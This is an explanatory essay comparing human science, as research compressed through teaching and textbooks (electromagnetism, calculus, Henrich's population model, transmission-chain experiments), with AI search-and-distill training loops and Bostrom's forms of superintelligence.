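# Human science as distillation of collective effort, and what it implies for AI

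## What does it mean to call human science a distillation of collective effort?

Researchers spend years, sometimes whole careers, finding things out. Teachers and textbook writers then pass on the results in a small fraction of that time, so the next generation starts its own research knowing more, with much the same brains. Some AI developers train their systems in a similar way. A system uses a lot of computation to search for good answers, and the developers then train a model to give those answers directly. Calling human science a distillation of collective effort means that the two processes are similar enough that we can learn something about one by studying the other.

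The theory of electromagnetism took about a century to develop and is a good example of how humans do science. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb established the law of force between electric charges in the 1780s. André-Marie Ampère published his law of the force between currents in 1825, and in 1831 Michael Faraday discovered that a changing magnetic field can drive a current. James Clerk Maxwell worked through the 1850s and 1860s to combine these results into one theory, for a time using mechanical models with rotating vortex tubes. In the mid-1850s Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured an electrical ratio remarkably close to the speed of light, but they did not make the connection, which Maxwell made in 1861. His theory had some twenty equations until Oliver Heaviside regrouped them into four in 1884, and in 1887 Heinrich Hertz produced evidence for the waves that the theory predicts.

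An undergraduate now covers electromagnetism in a term. A course calendar from MIT OpenCourseWare puts Coulomb's law in session 1 of 29, Ampère's law in session 12, Faraday's law in session 16 and Maxwell's equations in session 24. Every MIT undergraduate has to take the university's introductory course on the subject, according to the page for its online version, *Electricity and Magnetism*. The online version allots six weeks, at 8 to 14 hours a week, to the material from Faraday's law to electromagnetic radiation. That is at most 84 hours for work that took researchers more than thirty years. Students also don't have to learn the material in the order it was discovered. The OpenCourseWare calendar has two sessions on special relativity, a twentieth-century theory that Maxwell's equations helped to inspire, before it reaches Faraday's law.

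The comparison makes the term "distillation" seem a little more apt than it is. The online course requires classical mechanics and multivariable calculus, so students need many years of schooling before they start those 84 hours, and much of that schooling covers the results of even older research. Solving problems with Maxwell's equations also does not show that a student could have discovered them.

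### Search, distillation and the ratchet

Here, *search* means effort spent finding something new, whether by trial, experiment, proof or long reasoning, and much of it fails. *Distillation* turns the results of long search into a form that a learner can acquire or produce with much less effort. In machine learning, the word has the narrower meaning of training a model on another system's outputs. In human distillation, someone has to put the result into teachable form, as Heaviside did, and then someone, often a different person, has to learn it. The *acquisition cost* is the time and effort a newcomer needs to learn the result, and every newcomer has to spend that time and effort again.

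Students of cultural evolution compare the way people keep improvements, pass them on and build on them to a *ratchet*, a mechanism that lets a wheel turn only one way. The result is *cumulative culture*, knowledge and skill improved over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Researchers still dispute why the ratchet is so much stronger in humans than in other animals. A modelling paper, *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), examines whether small differences in how well the members of a species communicate could produce large differences in what the species learns over many generations. If so, humans could have acquired their breadth of knowledge without any large change in individual minds.

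A *search-and-distill loop* repeats search and distillation, each round starting from what the last one produced. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a plain account of the AI version in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Take a model, M₀, that answers quickly and without deliberation. Amplify it by letting it search, which may mean calling it thousands of times to explore and compare lines of reasoning. M₀ plus search performs better than M₀ alone and costs far more to run. Now train a new model, M₁, to predict what M₀ plus search would have answered, but without doing the searching. M₁ will fall somewhat short of the amplified system and will still beat M₀. Then let M₁ guide the search, and go round again:

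Mₙ₊₁ = distill(Mₙ + search)

The model keeps gaining because improving it also improves the search, which raises the target. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post about the DeepMind program that learned Go in this way. The part of the network that proposes moves learns to bypass a computationally intensive search, and the search becomes more powerful as the proposals improve. The improvement stops when the model can no longer get better at predicting what its amplified version would do.

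In early 2025, Ord thought it was far from clear that the method would work for language models as it had for Go. It might plateau quickly, or each round might need a much larger model to absorb the results. By mid-2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more confident that something similar had begun. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how AI might develop beyond human level, they judged it plausible that AI systems were already improving their successors by producing better training data with models that reason at length before answering.

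*Verification* comes between search and distillation. It means checking that a result is correct, or at least better than what came before, before anyone passes it on. A loop without this step would pass on errors along with discoveries. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) adapts the usual description of the ratchet as variation, selection and retention into four operations for a population of language models: generation, verification, memory and internalization (updating the models' own parameters). The table below follows this scheme, with the human steps alongside.

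| Step | Human science | AI training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New researchers learn what their field already knows | Developers take the current model |
| Search | Many people experiment, calculate and argue, often for years | The model generates many candidate answers or long chains of reasoning |
| Verification | Colleagues check proofs and repeat experiments | Software runs the code or checks the proof, or other models judge the answer |
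| Retention | Papers, treatises and textbooks hold what survived | A data store holds the outputs that passed |
| Distillation | Students attend courses and work through problem sets | Training adjusts the model's parameters until it gives the result directly |
| Next round | People who were born knowing none of it search from the new frontier | The improved model searches again |

The two columns match least closely in the last row. M₁ can be M₀ with more training, and developers can make as many exact copies of it as they like, which isn't possible with a physicist.

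### Turning speed and numbers into quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could far exceed ours, and that distinction makes it easiest to see how much depends on this loop.

The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry describes a speed superintelligence as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, reprinted on organism.earth, is an emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

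The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. An academic field shows the principle on a modest scale, since it solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. Existing fields do not meet the definition because they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence would have to outstrip. A research community of many millions, far better organized than ours, might meet it.

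Quality is harder to define. The EA Forum's entry *Quality superintelligence* requires a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which mostly restates the term. Katja Grace reports a more useful analogy in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter: a quality superintelligence would surpass us roughly as we surpass other animals. A chimpanzee given ten thousand times as long to think would presumably still not arrive at Maxwell's equations. On this scale, Bostrom regards a dull person and a clever one as having "nearly indistinguishable minds".

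Of the three, money buys speed and numbers most directly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, then for every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth. But they also note that more copies of a model do not make any one copy more intelligent. Extra copies help only when the work can be divided. In Grace's example, a person looking up a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little earlier than one.

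Developers could run one enormous search with many fast copies of a model, then distill the results by training a single model on them. Every later copy of that model would have the results without repeating the search. In Grace's summary, Bostrom's view is that the three forms of superintelligence differ in which tasks they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. Repeated search and distillation would be one way for this to happen, and it could start before any superintelligence exists.

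If the conversion works well and keeps working, more computing power makes a single system think better. If it works badly, the same computing power produces a larger and faster research organization whose members think no better than before. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, would amount to superintelligence. But such an organization could still get stuck on problems that require a single mind to hold more at once, or to see something that no member is equipped to see.

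In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that an AI system could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered five years ago, and could be expert in many sciences at once. Speed and parallel running would allow more training than fits in a human lifetime. After that much study, the system would certainly know a great deal. It might also have become a better mind, but that does not follow from its knowing more.

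### Knowledge, trained ability and innate capacity

In an 1825 essay on Milton, included in his *Critical and Historical Essays*, Thomas Babington Macaulay wrote that the pupils of the first thinkers in a science, "with far inferior intellectual powers, speedily surpass them in actual attainments". He thought any intelligent man could, with a few years of determined work, learn more mathematics than Newton knew after half a century. He made an exception for the arts, above all poetry. Macaulay measured nothing, and he was comparing ordinary students with pioneers whom we remember because they were exceptional, so his remark isn't evidence of whether people in general had become better or worse thinkers. But he was right that attainments can rise without a rise in intellectual powers.

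A civilization's knowledge is everything that its people, libraries and instruments hold between them. It can grow because there are more specialists, even if each person knows no more than before. Organization matters as much as learning. As Genewein and colleagues remark, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to stay alive, whatever books he owned.

Training increases what an individual can do. A student at the end of the term can calculate things that Coulomb could not, partly because the student has learned methods such as calculus, which is a way of thinking as well as a body of results. Cecilia Heyes's cognitive-gadgets hypothesis, on which *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* draws, goes further and proposes that we learn many of our reasoning procedures from our culture. So teaching may well raise *cognitive quality*, which is how well a mind thinks,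 apart from its speed and the number of minds working together. This also makes "human level" an awkward standard for AI, since people with better education and tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues address this by fixing a date. To count as superintelligence in their sense, an AI must outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and learning of 2010.

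*Innate capacity* is the part of cognitive quality that a person has before any teaching. A newborn today may go on to learn quantum mechanics, but that alone is no evidence that the child has a better brain at birth than a newborn in Coulomb's day had.

Genewein and colleagues instead divide the subject by mechanism. Genetic evolution sets how intelligent a mind could become with ideal teaching, cultural evolution supplies the teaching, and cooperative evolution divides the labour. They hold that culture and cooperation account for most of humanity's recent progress, because human genes change slowly. They state this as background without arguing for it at length, although the argument from human precedent depends heavily on it.

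The survey applies this scheme to AI by treating a system's code and hardware as its genes, and the data that one generation distils into the next as its culture. On that reading, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play through something like culture alone, with its "genes" unchanged. But one could also count a trained model's parameters as innate. Once training has written the results of a search into them, every copy of the model starts with those results. This seems closer to inheritance than to education, since children have to learn the physics their parents knew. Whether distillation can raise an AI system's innate capacity therefore depends partly on whether we treat the untrained design or the trained model as the equivalent of a newborn.

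If centuries of search and teaching have multiplied what our civilization knows and greatly raised what a trained person can do, but left innate capacity about the same, AI may face the same limit. Repeated rounds of search and distillation might then produce systems that know more and more but have no greater ability to think. Or innate capacity may have stayed the same for reasons specific to humans, such as that our brains can't be copied and we die.

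## How does knowledge build up when every learner starts from nothing?

When a skilled canoe builder dies, their knowledge is lost unless someone else has learned it. Their grandchildren are born unable to build a canoe. Each generation therefore has to relearn everything its society knows, and if most learners end up a little worse than their teachers, the society will slowly forget. Knowledge can grow only if something makes up for these losses and adds to what was already known.

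### The ratchet, step by step

According to Derex (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, the idea that human achievements accumulate dates back to 1714. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others gave it a mathematical form in the 1980s, and in 1993 Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" to explain why human and animal traditions differ so much. The ratchet metaphor is also Tomasello's. Caldwell (2020), in *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture*, explains that the metaphor distinguishes change that leaves later generations better off from change that is arbitrary or cyclical.

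Foragers in Tierra del Fuego used to make bone-tipped arrows. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a procedure with 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. It is hard to imagine one person working all of that out, but suppose people already know how to make a plainer arrow. Some makers experiment, some misremember what they learned and some are lucky, so their arrows differ (variation). Novices prefer to learn from the makers whose arrows work best (selection). They learn the procedure well enough to make arrows that are about as good (faithful transmission). When they later experiment themselves, they start from the better arrow (further improvement).

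Selection includes a simple kind of verification, since a hunter can see that an arrow flies straight without knowing why. Derex reports that people who copy whoever is most successful can keep and refine a technique that none of them understands. Researchers still disagree about whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it. Henrich argues that within a few generations people make most of the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only the unintuitive ones. After that, he argues, progress comes mainly from lucky errors and occasional experiments that other people copy.

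### Henrich's model of skill and population

Henrich, an anthropologist, turned this account into a model with an exact condition for when a skill improves and when it decays. There are N learners, and each has some level of skill, z. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Two numbers describe how the copying goes:

- *a* is the systematic loss. The most common result of copying is a skill level *a* below that of the person copied.
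- *b* is the spread of the results. The larger it is, the more learners differ from one another, and the more often one of them does better than the person they copied.

Both *a* and *b* depend on the task as well as the learner. If a technique is hard to imitate and everyone makes the same mistakes, *a* is large and *b* is small. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average lies above its peak by *b* times ε, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

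The change from one generation to the next has two parts. Choosing the best person to copy is a gain, because with N people the best is expected to be *b* ln N above the group's average. Copying that person is a loss, because the average learner falls short of them by *a* − *b*ε. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill:

Δz̄ = *b* ln N − (*a* − *b*ε) = −*a* + *b*(ε + ln N)

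Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* derives the same equation and checks it by simulation. Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05, in whatever units measure the skill:

| Learners (N) | Lead of the best person over the average | Average loss in copying | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| 31 | 0.172 | 0.171 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.230 | 0.171 | +0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.345 | 0.171 | +0.174 |

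With these values, each learner has slightly less than a 2% chance of outdoing the person they copy. In a group of 100, at least one learner will do so in about five generations out of six. In a group of ten, this happens in only about one out of six, and in the others the best new learner is worse than the best old one.

Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners that a group needs to keep a skill from decaying:

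N* = e^(*a*/*b* − ε)

In the example, the threshold is about 31 learners. It rises steeply with difficulty, since each increase of one in the ratio *a*/*b* multiplies it by about 2.7. *Model 9* compares a simpler skill with a ratio of 7 to a more complex one with a ratio of 9. The formula gives thresholds of about 616 and 4,550 learners. If a population fell from 5,000 to 1,000, the simpler skill would keep improving while the complex one decayed, even though the people were just as clever as before.

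Differences between learners are also useful in the model. A larger *b* means more bad copies as well as more good ones, but the next generation ignores the bad ones. Each extra learner helps less than the last, because the gain grows with the logarithm of N. In the example, going from 10 learners to 100 adds 0.115 per generation, and adding the same amount again takes another 900 learners.

If learners sometimes copy their parents instead of the best person available, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. A more serious simplification is that *a* never changes, so skill rises or falls at the same rate forever. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) instead lets the loss grow with the amount there is to learn. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tried more conservative assumptions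 about how skill varies and how selectively people copy, and found that Henrich's model largely held up.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain a case in which a population seemed to have lost accumulated knowledge. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Across the Bass Strait, Aboriginal Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

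Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. They have found no bone tools from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to learn. Henrich estimates that roughly 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians, out of a population of about 4,000, could have learned a given skill. Before the sea rose, their ancestors could also have learned from people on the mainland.

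Some archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. For instance, grease and ochre on the skin might have kept out the cold better than clothing. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate, had sewn capes, nets, barbed spears and bows. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. He also doubts that Tasmanians lost the skills by chance, because they had thousands of years to reinvent them. In his model, reinvention does not help for long, since a small group will lose the skill again.

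Critics dispute both the record and the general claim. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) state their conclusion in their title, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, and many of the same researchers made a wider argument in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016). *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of the Tasmanian evidence which found that Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. If so, the losses don't fit Henrich's model, which implies that the hardest skills should go first.

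The two sides disagree partly about what counts as complex. Henrich knew of the clothes and canoes, but he describes the clothes as single wallaby skins tied on with scraps, and the canoes as crude rafts that women often had to pull along while swimming. The definition also affects the mathematical results. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used the economist Herbert Simon's definition of complexity in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, population size had a much smaller effect.

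Comparisons between societies have not settled the question. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But the review that Fay and colleagues cite found no such pattern among hunter-gatherers, and *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions small populations that maintained highly complex technologies. Tasmania is a single case with a patchy record, so it would be a weak test of the model even if everyone agreed on what happened there. The model shows that a group could lose skills without its members becoming less intelligent, but it is still uncertain whether this happened in Tasmania.

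### Chains of people in the laboratory

Psychologists can observe something like the ratchet directly by running *transmission chains*. Participants attempt the same task one after another, and each passes something on to the next. Each participant counts as a generation.

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, studied how knowledge builds up using ten simple video games that almost none of their participants had played before. They put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game, then wrote a message to the next player, starting from the one they had received. Their pay depended partly on how well the next player did. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later players also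 needed fewer key presses to finish a level.

The researchers compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games the average chain got as far as the average lone player and used about as many lives. So a series of short-lived players could learn about as much as one long-lived player, but no more. The messages also helped chains recover from bad luck. In some chains a player failed the first level of a game that their predecessor had finished, but players who struggled tended to leave the message mostly unchanged, and the next player often did well again. The experiment probably makes the ratchet look more reliable than it usually is, because each player received the old text ready to edit and did not have to remember it.

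How much a learner needs from others depends on the task. In *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020) asked 624 people to build containers that would hold as many marbles as possible. Some folded a floating tray from waterproof paper, which is easy to copy by looking at a finished one. Others built a carrier from pipe cleaners, whose fuzz hides the joins. Six hundred participants worked in chains of ten. Depending on the chain, they had seven minutes to inspect earlier participants' containers, watch those participants work, or have them explain how to build one. The other 24 worked alone and built ten containers each.

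The paper trays improved over the generations at about the same rate in all conditions. With pipe cleaners, only the chains with teaching improved as fast as people working alone. Teaching clearly worked better than watching, but the researchers could not show that it led to faster improvement than inspecting finished tools. Watching may have done badly partly because the timetable kept participants from seeing a whole build. The clearer benefit of teaching was that chains lost less performance after an especially good pipe-cleaner carrier.

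Here too, the chains did no better than individuals with enough time. Neither experiment therefore produced cumulative culture in the strict sense, which requires results that one person could not achieve alone. Caldwell argues that because laboratory tasks have to be short, experiments should instead test whether learning from others becomes a more valuable shortcut with each generation. By the tenth generation of the pipe-cleaner chains with teaching, a participant could build a carrier after one lesson that was as good as those of people who had practised through ten rounds.

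What people pass on can also limit how much a chain of learners works out. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) asked 927 people to work out which of eight blocks belonged to a category. Each person watched as a machine tested two to six of the blocks, and received the previous person's answer for all eight. Errors tended to fall over the first few generations and then level off, often before people had found the right answer. A 2009 analysis by Beppu and Griffiths, which Whalen and colleagues built on, suggests why. If people passed on everything they believed, including how likely they thought each possibility was, the chain would eventually reach the truth. But if they passed on only examples, which the next person could not tell apart from their own observations, the chain would do no better than someone working alone. An answer alone is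 somewhere between the two, because it leaves out how sure the person who gave it was and why.

Even a chain with good feedback can settle on the wrong solution. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021), 1,250 people worked on virtual arrowheads in chains of ten. Participants saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory. In some chains, with 250 people in total, they did nothing more, and their arrowheads drifted towards the shape that people found most natural. In the other chains, participants then tested four variations for a score before submitting a final design, and the researchers varied how far the best possible design was from that natural shape. The average score was 950 out of 1,000 when the best design was closest to it, and 856 when it was furthest away.

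Thompson and Griffiths explain this with a model in which two forces act on the design in each generation:

next design = current design + step towards a higher score + λ(natural shape − current design) + random error

The number λ is larger when people see the design less clearly or have stronger expectations. Testing moves the design towards the best one, memory pulls it back towards the natural shape, and the design settles where the two balance. In the experiment, this was only about a third of the way from the natural shape to the best design. Scores did not clearly improve after the third generation, so more generations would probably not have helped. Giving people a drawing to keep might have helped a great deal, because it would have removed most of the pull from memory. Each person also had only one predecessor to copy, and Thompson and Griffiths leave open whether a choice of several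 would weaken or strengthen the bias.

### What the individual and the group each have to provide

In Henrich's model, *a* and *b* describe how individuals learn a particular task. People have to copy well enough to preserve most of a skill, but depart from what they learned often enough for someone to improve on it. N describes the group. No individual, however talented, can provide many other people to learn from, or ensure that someone will be there to learn from them. Derex adds that who is in contact with whom affects how much information reaches each person and how varied it is. Groups can also keep records, as the players did with their messages, so that knowledge survives a generation that makes poor use of it.

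A larger group contains better people to copy, but a learner still has to find them and take in what they do. Henrich's model assumes everyone can do this. Fay and colleagues tested this with paper planes, having participants learn from one, two or four earlier planes. The larger sets gave participants access to better designs, yet the planes flew further over the generations only when participants learned from a single plane. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes had overloaded people's working memory. A larger population may therefore be of little help to learners who cannot sort through the examples it provides.

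The ratchet can work even if later generations think no better than earlier ones. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, and skill in his model can still rise without limit. Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan's *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving* (2018) tested whether inheriting more knowledge also makes people better at finding new things. It put 168 students in 42 chains of four. Each student had 25 minutes to discover tools by combining items in a computer game, and each one after the first in a chain inherited the previous player's recipes. The second generation made 3.3 more tools than the first on average, and later generations made even more. Students who inherited recipes spent about eight minutes remaking the old tools, then found a new one about every five and a half minutes, however many they had inherited. They needed about as many guesses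 per new tool as the first generation had. But these students inherited only recipes, whereas the video-game players also passed on strategies, which might improve a person's ability to discover things more than extra recipes would.

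## How do textbooks and teaching compress years of research?

The students in Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan's game inherited recipes that they could use straight away. Researchers seldom leave anything so convenient, because they write papers for colleagues who already know the background. Someone then has to turn those papers into something a newcomer can learn, which took about two centuries for calculus.

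### Calculus, from the first papers to the classroom

In the early seventeenth century, mathematicians who wanted the area under a curve usually needed a separate argument for each kind of curve. Bonaventura Cavalieri worked through y = x, y = x² and so on up to y = x⁹. Students now learn one rule for all of them: the area under y = xⁿ between 0 and a is aⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made one method work for far more curves by showing that finding an area is the reverse of finding a slope.

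Newton worked out his version of calculus in the 1660s but published little of it for decades. Leibniz published his in 1684, in a six-page paper that gave rules with almost no justification, and even very good mathematicians found it hard to follow. The first textbook came out in 1696, written by the Marquis de l'Hôpital, who had paid Johann Bernoulli to teach him the subject. Better notation also helped. Leibniz wrote a slope as dy/dx, so the rule for combining two functions, dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx, looks like cancelling fractions. Newton's notation, which put dots over letters, doesn't show this resemblance, yet most British mathematicians kept using it until the early nineteenth century.

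At first nobody could say exactly what the "infinitely small" quantities in calculus were. Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the 1820s and Karl Weierstrass a generation later replaced them with limits. This made many proofs short and routine, and textbook writers dropped most of the earlier attempts. They also added exercises, which research papers don't have. Students need the practice, but the geometer William Thurston complains in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that sample solutions to every type of homework problem often make up for explanations students have not understood.

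Leaving out the dead ends saves time but gives students a false picture of how people made the discoveries. Kuhn argues in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that textbook writers must rewrite their books after every scientific revolution, and that the new books hide the revolution. They mention only the earlier work that looks like a step towards the current theory. Newton, for instance, credited Galileo with a law about the constant force of gravity, but Galileo hardly mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with defining a chemical element, but he was paraphrasing an old definition to argue that elements do not exist.

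Kuhn accepts this as a way of teaching but objects to the impression it leaves, that scientists add one fact after another like bricks to a building. He thinks the most important advances came from changing the questions. If he is right, students learn the results of research but little about how to do it.

### How much research goes into an hour of study?

Students also learn calculus earlier than they used to. According to Thurston's *Mathematical Education* (1990), American students in the 1940s usually began college mathematics with algebra. Calculus soon replaced it, and by the early 1960s the best high-school students were taking calculus before college. By 1990, two-thirds of Princeton's new students could skip at least one semester of calculus. But schools had also dropped side topics such as solid and spherical geometry, so the change can't be due to better explanations alone.

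The ratio of research to study can only be a rough estimate. Suppose a school course takes 150 hours in class and 150 hours of homework. For the research, Mesoudi gives a curve fitted to the number of mathematics abstracts published each year from 1868 to 1965:

n = 1400 e^(0.025(t − 1880))

If we extend the curve backwards, we get about 44,000 publications before 1870, by which time the theory of limits was largely in place. Suppose one in ten concerned calculus or its foundations, and each took half a year of work. That makes about 2,200 researcher-years, or 4.4 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. Each hour of study would then correspond to nearly 15,000 hours of research. If we count only 20 leading contributors, at ten years each, the ratio falls to about 1,300.

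| Assumption | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 2,200 | 200 |
| Hours of research, at 2,000 a year | 4.4 million | 400,000 |
| Hours of study | 300 | 300 |
| Research hours per study hour | about 15,000 | about 1,300 |
| Study time per researcher-year | about 8 minutes | 1.5 hours |

The shares and working times are guesses, and the broad count extends the curve two centuries beyond its data. Both versions also leave out the ten or so years of schooling that a student needs first. More importantly, the student does not learn everything the researchers found out, so the ratio measures omission as well as compression. Much of what the student misses may be of little value. Kenneth May, who compiled the counts behind Mesoudi's curve, also found that much of the mathematical literature in one field was of little use (cited in Collins, 1974, *The TEA Set*).

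By the same figures, 100,000 students taking the course would spend a total of 30 million hours on it, nearly seven times the broad estimate for the original research. An improvement in teaching that cut each student's time by 1% would save 300,000 hours in total, or 150 working years.

### Four thousand years of mathematics in school order

Mesoudi compared the dates of mathematical discoveries with the ages at which British students learn them:

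| Mathematics | When people developed it | Age of British students |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and basic arithmetic | about 2000 BC | 5–7 |
| Algebra | medieval period, above all by Arab scholars | 11–14 |
| Calculus and mechanics | 1680s | 16–18 |
| Measure theory | around 1900 | 22 or older |

A logarithmic curve fits the full comparison closely (R² = 0.97). Even master's students learned no mathematics discovered after about 1900. Between the ages of 6 and 17, a pupil covers roughly 3,700 years of mathematical history, or more than 300 years per year of school. The next five years of study cover only about 220 years of history. Mathematicians produced far more per year in later centuries, so the shorter span does not mean that students slow down.

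Schooling also follows history less closely than the curve suggests. The comparison leaves out abandoned ideas, such as the Babylonian base-60 number system, and university calculus courses usually begin with limits, which partly reverses the historical order. Physics students reach twentieth-century ideas much sooner; the MIT course, for example, has early sessions on relativity. Mesoudi accepts that the pattern may not hold in every subject. It probably fits mathematics so well because mathematics is what Thurston calls a tall subject, in which each layer depends on those below it. He found, for instance, that many calculus students still could not add fractions in symbolic form.

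### Compression on the page and in the mind

As a fifth-grader, Thurston realized that the answer to 134 divided by 29 is 134/29. Division had been a tedious chore, but now he could treat the fraction as an object and use it without doing the calculation. He ran to tell his father, who saw only two ways of writing the same thing. Thurston calls mathematics "amazingly compressible" because of experiences like this. A learner may struggle through an idea step by step for a long time, then see it as a whole and use it as a single step in something else. The notation already existed, but Thurston still had to learn to see the fraction this way himself. *The human brain and mathematics* (2021) suggests that such compression has less to do with removing redundancy than with forming "mental units", though how the brain does this remains an open question.

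*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures compression in MathLib, a library of more than 460,000 definitions, theorems and other entries in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The paper compares each entry's length as written with its length after every defined term is replaced by its definition, down to the most basic terms. The typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens, however many layers of definitions lay underneath. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, reaching about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms for the longest entry.

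Aksenov and colleagues' simplest model for this is the way we write numbers. With only a mark for one, writing 999,999 takes 999,999 marks. Adding symbols for ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000 reduces that to 54. In general, with a symbol for each power of ten, any number up to r takes at most 9(log₁₀ r + 1) marks. They prove that a similarly sparse set of abbreviations saves far less when the order of the symbols matters and the strings can be arbitrary. They infer that the mathematics people discover and value is a small part of all possible mathematics, the part where a few good definitions save an enormous amount of writing. This is plausible, although the library's contributors also chose what to include and how to divide it up.

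Short definitions can be hard to learn from. Thurston lists seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. He then adds one he numbers 37, a single sentence about Lagrangian sections of cotangent bundles that would mean nothing to most students. He remembers working hard to understand each way of thinking and reconcile it with the others. A precise definition removes most of the differences between them, so a student who learns only the definition misses much of what an expert understands.

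### Who does the explaining?

Thurston reports that mathematicians in the same specialty can often explain a major new proof to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to read as a paper. In conversation, people can draw, gesture and ask about whatever they don't understand.

Early in his career, Thurston proved several striking theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in the usual hard-to-read style. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field. By the 1990s, he thought few people understood the subject as well as specialists had in its heyday, even though the papers were still in the library. He blamed the difficulty of the papers and the impression that he would leave nothing for anyone else to prove. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on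 explaining how he thought and sent his course notes to about 1,200 people, and that field flourished.

This is one man's account of his own career, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget he was defending his work against criticism. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used that work as an example in an article on speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warn that informal explanation may be enough for a mathematician of his extraordinary power but not for others. His own story gives them some support, since readers told him that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks filling in the details of a single section.

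In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) use the title term for the backlog of ideas that nobody has explained or organized properly, and they blame the way research communities reward work. If N researchers all want to understand one another, each spends effort *a* explaining their own idea and effort *b* on every idea they read, so the total per person is roughly *a* + *b*N. As the field grows, poor explanations take more and more of its members' effort, until they specialize to cope. In a field of 1,000 people, an extra hour of writing that saved every reader one minute would save nearly 17 hours.

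Explaining an idea well often changes it, and Olah and Carter think it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. But people who do this work have no clear career path, and colleagues don't count it as a real research contribution. Olah and Carter rely on experience and argument rather than measurements, though Thurston had earlier made a similar complaint, that mathematicians give too much credit for theorems. Distill, the journal that published their essay, was meant to help, but in July 2021 it announced a one-year break, citing burnout among its volunteers and doubts about whether it needed to be a journal (Distill, 2021).

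### Skills that don't reach the page

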